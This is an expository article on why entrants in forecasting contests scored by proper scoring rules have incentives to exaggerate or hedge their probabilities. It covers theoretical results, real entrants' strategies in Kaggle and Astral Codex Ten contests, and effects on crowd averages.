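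When entrants' estimates are close together, an ordinary score produces very small differences in payment, so entrants have little reason to be precise. Lambert and colleagues therefore proposed an adaptive scheme in which half the group's reports adjust the scoring rule for the other half. Since nobody influences the rule that applies to them, if the others' reports are held fixed, each entrant does best by reporting honestly.

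Witkowski and colleagues test a version of this scheme in the expert-and-novice model described earlier, now with three novices, whose signals are each wrong 30% of the time. The scheme compares forecasters in pairs, and the reports of the other two, z and z′, multiply the difference between the pair's quadratic scores by

(z + z′ + 0.1)/2.1

An honest novice reports either 0.7 or 0.3. When the expert is in the pair, this multiplier is therefore about 0.71 if both of the other novices have a yes signal, 0.52 if their signals differ, and 0.33 if both have a no signal. If the event happens, these cases have probabilities of 49%, 42% and 9%, and the average multiplier is 0.6. If it does not happen, the probabilities are 9%, 42% and 49%, and the average is about 0.448.

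The expert's score therefore counts for more when the event happens. After a yes signal, the expert believes the probability is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.6/0.448 gives about 5.4 to 1, so the best report is about 0.843. After a no signal, the same calculation raises the report from 0.2 to about 0.25. In both cases, the expert reports a higher probability than they believe, despite knowing they are the most accurate forecaster in the group.

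Witkowski and colleagues stress that experts would also misreport under other scoring rules and with other numbers. In this example, however, reporting 0.843 instead of 0.8 raises the expert's chance of winning the prize by less than 0.03 percentage points.

Even the relative score can acquire an informative slope if forecasters choose how much to stake. In the betting version that Lambert and colleagues analyse in their 2014 paper, a player's score counts for slightly more when the total amount wagered is larger. They give an example with three players:

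- The first knows nothing and bets $1 for entertainment.
- The second bets $10 only after a signal that rules out the event, and otherwise stays out.
- The third always knows the outcome and bets $10.

A large pot is therefore a sign that the event will not happen. The first player believes the probability is 50% but does best to report 42/85, or about 49%. Lambert and colleagues show that this bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of participants. With equal fixed stakes it disappears, because the size of the pot then gives no information about the event.

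## Many questions: exaggerating from behind and hedging in front

Most contests have dozens or hundreds of questions, and many people believe that this removes the incentive to misreport. They reason that luck cancels out over enough questions, so the prize goes to whoever has the highest expected score, and an entrant maximises that score by being honest. Monroe and colleagues call this belief folklore and quote a remark by Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, that "in the long run it is best to be 'honest'". In context, Aldous is talking about expected score, and the remark is correct in that sense. He ends the same paper by noting that an entrant who only wants to win should not report truthfully under the usual rule.

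Monroe and colleagues are the first to analyze strategic behavior under the highest-total-wins rule with more than one question. They find one setting where the belief is false however many questions there are, and another where it is approximately true.

### The mean and the spread of a total

Suppose two entrants both know that each of m independent events has probability p. One reports p on every question and the other reports p + d. The second entrant's expected total is lower by

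md²

and the gap between the two totals has a standard deviation, the usual measure of random spread around an average, of

2d√(mp(1 − p))

The loss in expected score grows with the square of d, but the spread grows in proportion to d, so a small misreport adds a lot of variation while lowering the expected score very little. Frongillo and colleagues argue that entrants misreport because more variance can improve their chance of selection even when their expected score falls.

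Entrants want more variation in the score gap when they expect to finish behind, and less when they expect to finish ahead. Suppose an entrant expects to finish one point behind their only rival, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. Their chance of winning is 16%. If a misreport leaves them 1.2 points behind but raises the standard deviation to 1.5, their chance rises to 21%. The rival could raise their own chance from 84% to 91% by giving up 0.2 points of the lead to cut the standard deviation to 0.6. If the two were evenly matched, each would win half the time whatever the standard deviation, so neither would have a reason to give up expected score to change it. Monroe and colleagues compare this to the end of a basketball game, when the trailing team tries more three-point shots and the leading team runs down the clock.

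One entrant trails the other by 0.2 points with ten questions left. Everyone knows that each remaining event has a probability of 0.7, and the leader reports 0.7 on all of them. If the trailing entrant does the same, the two earn identical scores on those questions and the leader is certain to win. If the trailing entrant reports 0.8 on all of them instead, they lose 0.1 points on average but overtake the leader whenever nine or ten of the events happen, which gives them a 15% chance of winning. A leader who expected this could also report 0.8 and keep the lead.

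### One entrant against ninety-nine honest ones

In a large field, even the best forecaster may want a more variable score, because winning requires beating the highest of many other scores.

Suppose 100 entrants face 100 independent questions, and all know and report that each event has a probability of 0.7. They tie, and each has a 1% chance of winning the tie-break draw. Now one of them reports 0.72 on every question. Relative to the others, this entrant gains 0.0116 points on each event that happens and loses 0.0284 on each one that does not. They win outright if at least 72 of the events happen, tie with everyone if exactly 71 happen, and otherwise lose. Their chance of winning is about 38%. The misreport lowers their expected total by 0.04 points, from 79.

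Most of this gain comes from differing from the other entrants, and very little comes from the size of the difference. A report of 0.701 does even better, winning 46% of the time, because it wins whenever at least 71 events happen. The entrant who makes this report wins alone, while the 99 honest entrants have to split their wins. Against a single honest rival, reporting 0.72 would lower the entrant's chance of winning from 50% to 42%.

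Adding questions limits how far an entrant can usefully exaggerate. With 10,000 questions instead of 100, reporting 0.72 wins only 1.4% of the time, hardly better than honesty, but reporting 0.702 wins 41% of the time. By the formulas above, d must shrink in proportion to 1/√m to keep the expected loss in score small relative to the spread. In this example, then, the long-run belief is right that large misreports stop helping, but wrong that the incentive to misreport disappears.

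This is not an equilibrium, because the other entrants would not stay at 0.7. If a second entrant reports 0.68, they win about 37% of the time, mostly when 68 or fewer events happen. The 98 remaining honest entrants then win only when the number of events is close to 70, and each has about a 0.25% chance, so all of them would do better to change their reports too. Entrants could also raise some reports and lower others. For example, someone who reports 0.72 on half the questions and 0.68 on the rest would also win about 37% of the time against an honest field. Many such combinations are possible, and nobody has worked out which reports the entrants in a contest of this size would settle on.

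### Protecting a lead

A forecaster who is well ahead does better by moving their reports towards the others'. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that each of ten independent events has a probability of 0.9, and the only rival reports 0.5 for all of them. The table shows what happens when the forecaster reports the same probability for every event, with ties split evenly.

| Report | Expected lead | Standard deviation of lead | Chance of winning |
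|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 93.0% |
| 0.9 (honest) | 1.6 | 0.76 | 95.9% |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 99.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 99.8% |

The honest report wins outright 93.0% of the time and ties another 5.7%. Reporting 0.7 instead wins outright 98.7% of the time, because it reduces the expected lead by only a quarter but halves its spread.

When each entrant gives the same probability for every question, the winner is the one whose number is closest to the fraction of events that happen. The honest report of 0.9 beats 0.5 if that fraction is above 0.7, while the hedged report of 0.7 beats 0.5 if it is above 0.6. So the hedged report wins whenever the honest one would, and it also wins or ties in some cases where the honest one would lose or tie.

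The main theorem of Monroe and colleagues extends this argument to rivals who are only roughly honest. As in the one-question contest between an informed and an uninformed entrant, one entrant knows whether each event has probability p or 1 − p, and all the others believe 0.5. To simplify the notation, relabel the outcomes so that the informed entrant believes p on every question, with p below one half. Let p* be the number halfway between p and one half. Suppose every entrant's reports lie within ε of their beliefs, measured by the root-mean-square distance over all the questions. The theorem states that the informed entrant then does strictly better by reporting p* on every question, provided that there are at least 21 questions and that

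ε < ½ − √(p*(1 − p*)) − 2/√m

The right-hand side must be positive, which requires p to be far enough from one half for the given number of questions. It follows that no equilibrium can have everyone reporting within ε of their beliefs. The proof uses the fact that, under the quadratic score, the forecaster whose list of reports is nearest to the list of outcomes in ordinary distance wins. If many events go against the informed entrant's expectations, p* is nearer to the outcomes than the honest report is; otherwise, p* is nearer than any rival's report.

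If the informed entrant knows that events are 90% likely to go a certain way, the right-hand side is about 0.042 − 2/√m, so the theorem applies only with about 2,300 questions or more. Monroe and colleagues' example uses 32 questions at this probability, too few to meet their printed conditions. However many questions there are, the theorem rules out only equilibria in which everyone stays within about 0.042 of their beliefs, much less than the recommended hedge of 0.2. It also does not show which entrants depart from honesty.

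The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the ten-question example shows. A more serious reservation is that the leader gains very little from hedging in long contests. With 100 questions, an honest leader who believes 0.9 would lose to a rival at 0.5 less than once in ten million contests. At 2,300 questions, where the theorem starts to apply, the chance of losing is below one in 10^150. Hedging is still strictly better for a leader who cares only about winning, but even a tiny concern for the score would make honesty better.

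Hedging matters more when the leader's advantage is modest. Suppose the leader knows that each event is 60% likely to go a certain way and the rival again reports 0.5. Over 100 questions, a leader who reports honestly wins 84.5% of the time, while one who reports 0.55 wins 93.6% of the time but has an expected score a quarter of a point worse. So a contest with 100 questions can still give a leader a substantial reason to hedge. The strength of that reason depends on how large the expected lead is compared with its spread. Leaders must also know roughly how far ahead they are, so a later section considers hiding the standings.

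### Exact equilibria for one and two questions

The theorem rules out honest equilibria but leaves open what entrants would do instead. Monroe and colleagues solve the same model exactly for very small contests. With one question and two entrants, both report 0 or 1, as an earlier section showed. If p is the probability of the less likely outcome, the informed entrant wins with probability 3/4 − p/2.

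With n entrants, the informed one still reports the likelier outcome as certain and all the others still guess. The general formula that Monroe and colleagues print does not reduce to their own value for two entrants, but counting the cases directly gives the informed entrant a chance of

(1 − p)(2/n)(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) + p/(n2ⁿ⁻¹)

With ten entrants and p = 0.3, the entrant who knows the true probability has a 14.0% chance of winning, while each of the nine others has a 9.6% chance. Knowing the true probability therefore raises the chance of winning by only about four percentage points.

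With two questions, neither entrant reports certainty on both. Monroe and colleagues describe the equilibrium for two entrants when p is between 1/3 and 1/2. For p = 0.4, it is as follows:

- The informed entrant reports 0.5 on both questions 37.5% of the time. Otherwise they pick one question at random, report its likelier outcome as certain, and report 0.5 on the other.
- The uninformed entrant reports 0.5 on both questions 75% of the time. Otherwise they choose 0.25 or 0.75 at random for each question.

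The informed entrant wins 56.25% of the time. If they reported their actual beliefs, they would win only about 44% of the time, less often than their uninformed opponent. This is because the opponent usually reports 0.5 on both questions. Honest reports of 0.4 beat that only if neither event happens, which has a probability of 36%, whereas reporting 0 on one question and 0.5 on the other wins 60% of the time.

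The same entrant therefore sometimes hedges and sometimes exaggerates, and which effect is larger on average depends on p. When p is below about 0.349, the informed entrant's average report is closer to one half than their belief is, and above that it is slightly further away. The uninformed entrant's reports average 0.5, which is their honest belief, although any single report may differ from it. Monroe and colleagues have no exact solution for three or more questions, and they do not know whether hedging by the informed entrant and exaggeration by the others could both persist in equilibrium.

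### When two entrants are evenly matched

The folklore is more accurate when two entrants have similar skill and are uncertain about each other's reports. Monroe and colleagues prove in their second theorem that each entrant will then report close to what they believe on every question.

To follow the argument, fix all but one of an entrant's reports. The score gap on those other questions is uncertain, and the remaining question can move it by at most one point in either direction. Now plot the chance of winning against the score on the remaining question. If the curve is almost straight over that short range, the chance of winning is approximately

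constant + slope × score

A reward that rises in a straight line with the score keeps honesty optimal, as the previous section explained. Suppose the entrant's chance of winning stays within e of such a line, whose slope is β. Misreporting by d then lowers the chance of winning by βd² along the line, and the curve's deviation from the line can offset at most 2e of that loss. The best report therefore lies within √(2e/β) of the entrant's belief.

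With many questions, the gap approximately follows a normal curve whose standard deviation grows like √m, so the slope near the middle shrinks like 1/√m. The central limit theorem, the standard result on sums of many random quantities, allows an error that also shrinks like 1/√m, which is too large for the argument to work. Monroe and colleagues therefore use a more precise approximation, called an Edgeworth expansion, which reduces the error to about 1/m. Dividing this error by the slope and taking the square root gives a bound on the misreport that shrinks like m^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many questions.

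The theorem has three main conditions:

- The score gaps vary smoothly, which they can do if the entrant is uncertain about the rival's exact reports. In practice this means that ties are very unlikely.
- Whatever the entrant reports, the total score gap has a standard deviation of at least four points.
- The entrant expects a close contest. Honest reports must give a chance of winning not far below one half, and no other reports may give a chance far above it. Roughly, the chance must stay between 20% and 80%.

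Monroe and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for real contests, but the second is hard to meet. If every event is a coin toss and the rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an entrant who reports 0.5 on every question needs 180 questions before the standard deviation reaches four points. The condition is even harder to meet when the rival's reports are easier to predict. The constants in the proof are also so large that the bound falls below 1, the largest misreport possible, only with about 27 million questions or more. The theorem is therefore good evidence that misreports shrink between equals, but an organiser cannot use it to work out how honest the forecasts will be in a contest of ordinary length.

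The last condition also limits how far adding questions can help. If one forecaster is more accurate than the other by a fixed amount, the expected lead grows in proportion to m, while the spread grows only like √m. In Aldous's simulations of a 100-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 0.10 beat one whose probabilities were off by 0.15 in 78% of contests, close to the theorem's upper limit of about 80%. Four times as many questions would quadruple the expected lead but only double the spread, so the better forecaster would win about 94% of the time. The contest would then be too uneven for the theorem to apply, and the better forecaster would have a lead to protect.

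Adding questions thus has opposite effects on the second and third conditions. There must be enough questions to make the total score gap vary widely, but few enough that the best forecaster still has peers, as Monroe and colleagues put it. They expect the result to apply to geopolitical tournaments, which don't have too many questions, and to data science contests with noisy leaderboards.

### More than two entrants

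Neither theorem describes a typical contest, in which several good forecasters compete alongside many weaker ones. The hedging theorem allows any number of rivals but assumes they are all ignorant, while the approximate-honesty theorem covers only two entrants. Monroe and colleagues present their claims about larger fields as conjecture.

They expect honesty to weaken quickly as more forecasters enter. Even if all are equally skilled, each must beat the highest score among the others, so each is in effect behind and has a reason to exaggerate. The example with 99 honest rivals illustrates this reasoning but does not show how everyone would behave in equilibrium. A single dominant forecaster, which would favour hedging, seems rare to them.

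It is less clear what the weak entrants would do. Exaggerating increases the variance of their scores but lowers their expected score, which was already low. In numerical experiments with many questions, Monroe and colleagues found no form of exaggeration that helped the uninformed entrant. They conjecture that exaggerating is not a good response at all in the limit. They also conjecture that the highest-total-wins rule still selects the best forecaster with high probability in some equilibrium, despite dishonest reports, and that the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants.

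*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers, assumes that all entrants share the same beliefs. It treats each complete list of outcomes, such as "yes, no, yes", as a target that entrants try to be closest to. The paper proves that if the number of entrants is at least 2 divided by the probability of the least likely list, there is an equilibrium in which nobody randomises and every report is 0 or 1. As the number of entrants grows, the share who bet on each list approaches that list's probability, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of entrants.

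For example, suppose two independent events each have a probability of 0.7. The probability that both happen is 0.49, each of the two mixed results has a probability of 0.21, and the probability that neither happens is 0.09. With 100 entrants, 49 report that both events will happen, 21 report each mixed result, and 9 report that neither will happen. Everyone has a 1% chance of winning, and anyone who switched to another group would have a lower chance because that group would have one more person sharing the win. On each question, 70 of the 100 entrants report 1 and the rest report 0, so the average report is 0.7. The earlier example of ten people who split eight to two on a single event is the same equilibrium with one question.

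This theorem applies only when entrants greatly outnumber the possible lists of outcomes, and the number of lists doubles with every question. It requires 23 entrants for two events with a probability of 0.7 each, and about 340,000 for ten such events. A contest with 100 questions and a few hundred entrants is far outside this range, and its equilibrium is still unknown, even if everyone has identical beliefs.

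### Questions that share a cause

All of these results for several questions, apart from the 2026 theorem, assume that the events are independent. If many questions depend on the same underlying event, a long contest may in effect contain only a few questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a set of political and economic questions about 2025, asked in September 2024. Many of the answers depended on who would win the American presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over the two possible winners, but according to the paper, someone who wanted a very high score should treat one of them as certain to win.

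Suppose an election is a coin toss and there are 100 questions. Each event has a probability of 0.8 if one party wins and 0.2 if the other does, so the honest report on every question is 0.5. An entrant who reports 0.8 on every question lowers their expected score by nine points. But if the first party wins, about 80 of the events happen and this entrant almost certainly beats everyone who reported 0.5, so their chance of winning the contest is about 50%. If the 100 events were independent coin tosses, reporting 0.8 would lower the entrant's expected score by the same nine points, but they would win only about 0.1% of the time.

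## What entrants in real contests have done, and whether it hurts the crowd forecast

Ryan Kupyn won a forecasting contest by betting heavily on one event that would affect the answers to many questions. In January 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and two amateur statisticians collected probabilities from 508 people on 71 yes-or-no questions about the year ahead. They later scored the answers with the logarithmic rule. Kupyn, who does forecasting research at Amazon, thought other entrants underrated the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and he expected an invasion to move inflation and asset prices far from what most people predicted. He therefore gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given them in isolation, explaining that "last place was no worse than second" in Alexander's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023).

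This is the same kind of bet as backing one side in an uncertain election when many other questions depend on the result. Kupyn thinks he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

### What entrants admit to

An organiser can't see what entrants believe, so a strange forecast doesn't prove that an entrant misreported their belief. The best evidence comes from entrants who describe what they did.

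Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth in the same contest, used the pseudonym field on the entry form to dispute the form's statement that there was no strategic advantage in giving anything but honest predictions. He called this "totally false" because he cared only about his chance of doing very well, and said he was being overconfident on purpose, which would slightly lower his expected score. He added that he would have been honest if Alexander had asked for honesty, but Alexander had promised the winner "eternal glory".

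Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research company Battelle, used a much more elaborate strategy to win Kaggle's 2017 college basketball contest. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams in the American championship, and Kaggle scored them with the logarithmic rule on the games that were played. Landgraf described his method in an interview quoted at length in the blog post *Wisdom of week 20* (2017). He built a model of the games, and used the submissions from 2015 to train a second model of what his competitors would submit. He then simulated the tournament and the rival entries 10,000 times, and looked for the submission that most often finished in the top five, the prize-winning places.

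A general-purpose search program was slow and gave poor results. Landgraf instead drew many pairs of candidate entries from his model's posterior, the range of probabilities that remained plausible given the data, and kept the pair that did best in the simulations. He estimated that his honest forecast, the average of that range, had a 15% chance of finishing in the top five, and that the chosen pair had a 25% chance. Some of this gain comes from having a second entry, which is no help to an entrant who submits the same honest forecast twice but lets one who departs from it cover two different ways the tournament might go.

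Michael Lopez, who won the first of these contests in 2014 with a colleague, uses the second entry more crudely. In *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, he admits that they submit the same model twice and change only the forecast for the final. One entry gives a 100% chance of winning to the team from the left side of the bracket, and the other gives it to the team from the right. One of the entries is therefore sure to get a perfect score for the final, where an honest forecast of 50% would lose 0.69 points. Lopez estimated from simulations of the 2014 tournament that this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest, though he concedes that it seems disingenuous.

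He also estimated that naming a single first-round upset as certain would have raised their chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. They have decided not to do this, even though they know that choice makes them less likely to win.

Another entrant in 2014 submitted many entries under different names, each with a different upset marked as certain. This person finished ahead of Lopez before Kaggle disqualified them. One of the upsets was Mercer's victory over Duke. The entry that marked it as certain lost no points on that game, while an entrant who gave Mercer a 5% chance lost 3.

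In the following year's contest, the winner's average score was 0.439 and the median team's was 0.489, according to *Predicting the NCAA Basketball Tournament for Fun and Profit* (2015), by the entrants Jonathan Arfa and Brian Femiano. Kaggle reverses the scale, so lower is better. Over 63 games, the difference is about 3.2 points. One correct bet on a 5% upset, worth about 3 points, would have taken the median team almost to first place.

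MacKay admits to the opposite kind of misreport. In 2010, the mathematics department at the University of York ran a tournament on the football World Cup, with forecasts due in rounds. With a few games to go, MacKay was leading and his head of department was second. To protect his lead, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, and noticed that they almost exactly matched the bookmakers'. It turned out that the head of department had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities throughout, so MacKay had ended up copying his closest rival. This is an effective hedge because identical reports earn identical scores.

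Other players gambled. The department switched from the Brier score to the logarithmic score after 2014, but some players still put all their probability on one result towards the end, and some finished with a score of minus infinity because they had given the actual result no chance. It is hard to believe that anyone honestly thought a football result impossible, so these forecasts are good evidence of gambling, although some players may just have been having fun.

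Alexander's contest now prevents such late moves. According to *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), a single snapshot of forecasts in January determines the rankings and how a $10,000 prize pool is divided.

### How common is it?

Entrants' impressions of one another suggest that gambling is common near the top of the Kaggle table. Arfa and Femiano, who finished 79th of 341 teams in 2015, advised others to "gamble more" by adjusting a few predictions by hand, and said most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had done so. Lopez says several recent teams in the top five had picked upsets. One example he gives is BAYZ, which finished third in 2016 and was among the bottom 15 in each of the next two years. He thinks BAYZ fell because it kept betting on upsets and they stopped happening, not because it got worse.

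These are judgments from the outside, and Lopez's own entry shows how easily they could be wrong. He is fairly sure that he and his colleague typed "Ohio" instead of "Ohio State" in 2014, which gave a good team a mediocre rating. Ohio State then lost to Dayton in the first round, so the mistake helped Lopez and his colleague win the contest. Anyone inspecting their entry could have mistaken the error for a deliberate bet on an upset.

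The contest with a question on Joe Biden's margin in Georgia is weaker evidence still. It had one prize, and Sempere and Lawsen argue in their post on incentive problems in forecasting tournaments that a close race might be the most likely outcome, but that an entrant would do better to forecast a more lopsided one because so many rivals would forecast a close race. Kupyn used the same reasoning when he estimated his chance of winning as the probability that his predictions were accurate divided by the density of rivals with similar predictions.

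Suppose a close result has a 60% chance and 90 entrants forecast it, while a clear Biden win has a 20% chance and five forecast it. If everyone who forecasts the correct result is equally likely to come first, a newcomer has about a 0.7% chance of the prize by forecasting a close result and about a 3.3% chance by forecasting a clear Biden win. Sempere and Lawsen do not examine what entrants submitted, so their example shows that entrants had an incentive to exaggerate, but not whether any did.

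There seems to be no systematic study of how many contest entrants misreport on purpose. The Kaggle contest would be a good place to do one because it draws so many entries. Landgraf beat more than 440 competitors in 2017 (Battelle, *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*), and by 2026 there were 3,485 entries (LaRock, 2026, *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*). The larger field should make gambling more attractive, but to identify deliberate misreporting, a study would also need to find out what the entrants believed.

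Alexander's winners offer a little evidence that most people do not strategise. Seven people shared the top five places because of a dispute over how some questions had turned out. Five of them described their approach, and only Kupyn said that he had reported something other than his beliefs. Another, known as PPV, skipped every question on which they expected to be average or worse. The contest filled in blank answers with those of the first person to enter, who finished fifth, so PPV was in effect copying him on those questions. A third put more weight than most people on nothing much changing.

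The scores of the whole field are harder to interpret. About 11% of entrants did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. They must have been confident and wrong on some questions, but either strategic exaggeration or sincere overconfidence would produce such scores.

### Why exaggeration can improve an average

Many organisers care less about individual forecasts than about the crowd forecast, which is usually the average. In a famous example, Francis Galton reported that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, one pound short of the truth. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that the best guessers won prizes, a detail people sometimes omit. They conclude that competition can make the average better.

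An average of honest forecasts gives too much weight to shared information. Suppose everyone has read the same news, which suggests a value of 100, and each person also has some private evidence. The true value is 130, and the private evidence is noisy but right on average. If each person honestly gives two thirds of the weight to the news, their average forecast is about 110. Each person is right to rely on the news, because their own evidence is unreliable. But averaging many forecasts cancels out the errors in the private evidence and leaves the error in the news, so the average would be more accurate if everyone ignored the news.

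A contest pushes people to give more weight to their private evidence. Those who do will be close to the outcome less often, but they will have fewer rivals nearby when they are.

In the model of Lichtendahl and colleagues, each forecaster names a number, and the one closest to the outcome wins. The outcome is an unknown mean plus random variation. One can measure information about the mean by the number of past outcomes that would be equally informative. The shared information, including what everyone believed at the start, is worth m observations, and each forecaster's private signal is worth n. An honest forecaster gives the private signal a weight of

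n/(m + n)

When n is at most 1 and the crowd is very large, there is an equilibrium in which everyone instead gives it a weight of

w = [√(n² + 4nm(m + 1)) − n] / (2m)

This is always more than the honest weight, and it reaches 1 when n = 1. When n exceeds 1, the private signals are so close together that forecasters can't stand out just by relying on them. In equilibrium, they ignore the shared information and add random noise to their private signals.

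The table applies the formulas of Lichtendahl and colleagues to the case m = 2. The last two columns show how much the expected squared error changes when forecasters compete instead of reporting honestly.

| Private signal (n) | Honest weight on it | Weight in the contest | Error of the crowd average | Error of one forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.55 | −21% | +61% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | −22% | +54% |
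| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | −18% | +50% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1, plus noise | −5% | +71% |

If the random variation in the outcome has a variance of 1, even someone who knew the mean would have an expected squared error of 1. For n = 1, the honest crowd's error is 1.22 and the competitive crowd's is 1, so competition removes all the avoidable error from the crowd forecast. However, the individual forecasters' error rises from 1.33 to 2. Lichtendahl and colleagues warn firms against holding such a contest and later punishing people for poor individual forecasts.

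The benefit to the crowd shrinks as private signals become more informative. For n of at least 1, the formulas imply that competition can reduce the crowd's error by at most 1/(4n + 1), which is 20% for n = 1 and about 5% for n = 5. A small crowd also benefits less, because the errors in the private signals don't fully cancel. If everyone uses the large-crowd weights with m = 2 and n = 1, the strategic average is better than the honest one only when there are more than four forecasters.

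All of this depends on forecasters finding the equilibrium. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) calls this line of research theoretical, and Lichtendahl and colleagues present the advantage of competitive crowds as a hypothesis to test in experiments.

Their model concerns estimates of a number, but averaging probabilities has a similar weakness. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and each of many people receives an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. An honest person reports 0.7 or 0.3, depending on the signal. If the event is going to happen, 70% of people report 0.7 and 30% report 0.3, so the average is 0.58, even though the signals combined are enough to make the crowd almost certain. If everyone exaggerated to 1 or 0, the average would be 0.7, which is closer to the truth.

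### Correcting the average without exaggeration

Witkowski and colleagues reply that an organiser does not have to use a simple average. Some methods move the average further from 50%, which is called extremizing. Others combine the odds implied by the reports. Witkowski and colleagues say the best such methods consistently beat simple averaging in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

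In the previous example, an organiser who knows that the signals are right 70% of the time can treat an honest average of 0.58 as near certainty. In the news example, if the organiser knows that the news suggests 100 and that honest forecasters give their private evidence one third of the weight, an average of 110 is one third of the way from 100 to the answer. The organiser can therefore work out the answer, 130, without competition. Competition partly corrects the average when the organiser doesn't know these things.

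Exaggeration also destroys information that a good method could use. Suppose an event again starts at 50%, and six people have independent evidence about it. Two have strong evidence for the event and honestly report 0.9. The other four have weak evidence against it and report 0.4. To combine the evidence, we multiply the odds:

9 × 9 × (2/3)⁴ = 16

The odds are 16 to 1, so the probability is about 94%. If all six exaggerate, the organiser sees two reports of 1 and four of 0, which average 0.33. The honest reports would have averaged 0.57, which is correctly above 0.5. The organiser also can't tell from the exaggerated reports that the two people in the minority knew more. A method that multiplies odds can't use a report of exactly 1, because its odds are infinite, unless the organiser first limits how extreme reports can be.

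Evidence from real contests is less clear than these examples. In *Who Predicted 2022?*, the average of all 508 entrants scored at the 84th percentile of individuals. Neyman, one of the two statisticians, tried a more sophisticated method that reached only the 85th. Averaging just 12 people with an earlier record as superforecasters made much more difference, reaching the 97th percentile. In *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024), Alexander reports that the average of all participants reached the 95th percentile the following year.

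So a simple average can do well in a contest with a few known exaggerators, because so few people hardly affect it. If 25 of the 508 had reported 1 instead of 0.8 on some question, the average would have risen by only 0.01. We can't tell from these results whether competition made the crowd more accurate, because nobody knows what the entrants would have said without a prize.

A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, commented on Sempere and Lawsen's post that moving the crowd forecast away from 50% had improved its Brier score, even when entrants could see the crowd forecast before making their own. If most entrants had already been exaggerating in the same direction, this should help less. But exaggerators can also cancel out, as in the earlier example where eight people report 1, two report 0, and the average is 0.8, the honest forecast. The developer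 calls it purely speculative to conclude that an incentive for overconfidence is good.

### Effort and information lost to the contest

Even where exaggeration does not harm the average, the contest may have another drawback for the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues object that entrants spend effort on predicting one another that they could have spent on predicting the events. Landgraf's model of his rivals, for example, added no information about basketball. When he entered again in 2018, he brought in a second Battelle statistician to help improve the optimization.

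It's unclear how typical this is. Kupyn did no research for his winning entry, and his contest allowed only five minutes of research per question, so his strategy probably took little time away from forecasting.

Sempere and Lawsen are also concerned that tournament entrants may withhold useful facts to avoid helping their rivals, or spread misleading arguments to hurt them. Entrants may also avoid hard questions if they can choose which to answer. Someone with an average Brier loss of 0.16 can expect to raise that average by answering any question with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know that probability exactly. Where a platform rewards people for making many predictions, entrants can rise in the rankings by copying the community's median forecast, which adds no information to that forecast.

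Relative scores, which compare entrants with the crowd, deal with some of these problems. The Cultivate Labs developer points out that, under such scores, copying the crowd earns the same as not answering, and people have a reason to answer questions the crowd has got wrong. In a separate comment, Lawsen objects that these scores strongly discourage people who rightly disagree with the crowd from posting their evidence.

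The developer accepts that entrants have a reason to hide useful facts, but argues that their probabilities are still visible and show what they believe. The probabilities show this only if entrants report honestly, and the developer admits regularly worrying that prizes for the top few give entrants a reason not to.

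## Luck, the winner's curse and overconfident winners

Here, the best forecaster is the one whose reports are closest to the true probabilities, measured by root-mean-square distance. Even if every entrant in a contest reports honestly, the best forecaster may not win, because a score depends on how the events turn out as well as on how good the forecasts were. An organiser who plans to hire the winner would want to know how often the best forecaster comes first, who tends to win otherwise, and how much of the winning score will carry over to the next set of questions.

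### How often the best forecaster comes first

Suppose 100 events each have a probability of exactly 0.5. One entrant knows this, reports 0.5 every time and scores 75 points whatever happens. A rival reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random. Each of the rival's reports scores 0.84 if it leans towards the actual outcome and 0.64 if it leans away, so the rival expects 74 points, with a standard deviation of one point. The rival therefore beats the entrant who knows the true probabilities by scoring more than one standard deviation above this expected total, and MacKay puts the chance of that at about 16%. Over 400 questions the chance falls to about 2%, because the expected gap grows to four points while its standard deviation grows only to two.

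The entrant who knows the truth fares much worse against more rivals. If ten people guess in this way independently, there is only a 23% chance that none of them finishes ahead of that entrant. With 99 such rivals, the chance is below one in a million. The luckiest of the 99 will typically score about 76.5, while the entrant who knows the truth always scores 75.

Aldous found the same effect in simulations of a more varied contest and named it the prediction tournament paradox. His contest has 100 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. On each question, a contestant with error σ reports the true probability plus or minus σ, with the sign chosen at random and the result kept between 0 and 1. The better forecaster usually wins one-on-one comparisons. A contestant with no error wins 73% of contests against one who is off by 0.05, 87% against one who is off by 0.1,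 and 99% against one who is off by 0.2.

Aldous then simulated a contest with 300 people, whose errors rose evenly from 0 to 0.3. The most accurate contestants never won. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate, who was off by about 0.1 on every question. His explanation is that the top few contestants make almost identical predictions and so score almost the same, as if they were a single person. Contestants with larger errors make more varied predictions, and a few of them happen to err mostly toward what occurs.

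A rough calculation shows why the winner comes from that part of the field. In Aldous's model, a contestant with error σ expects to finish 100σ² points behind a perfect forecaster, and the gap has a standard deviation of about 8.2σ. If the contestant's luck is z standard deviations better than average, they finish ahead by

8.2zσ − 100σ²

points, which is largest when σ is 0.041z. Among a hundred or so contestants of similar ability, the luckiest is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better off than average. That gives a σ of about 0.1 and a score one point above the perfect forecaster's. With a σ of 0.01, the same luck would be worth only 0.2 points.

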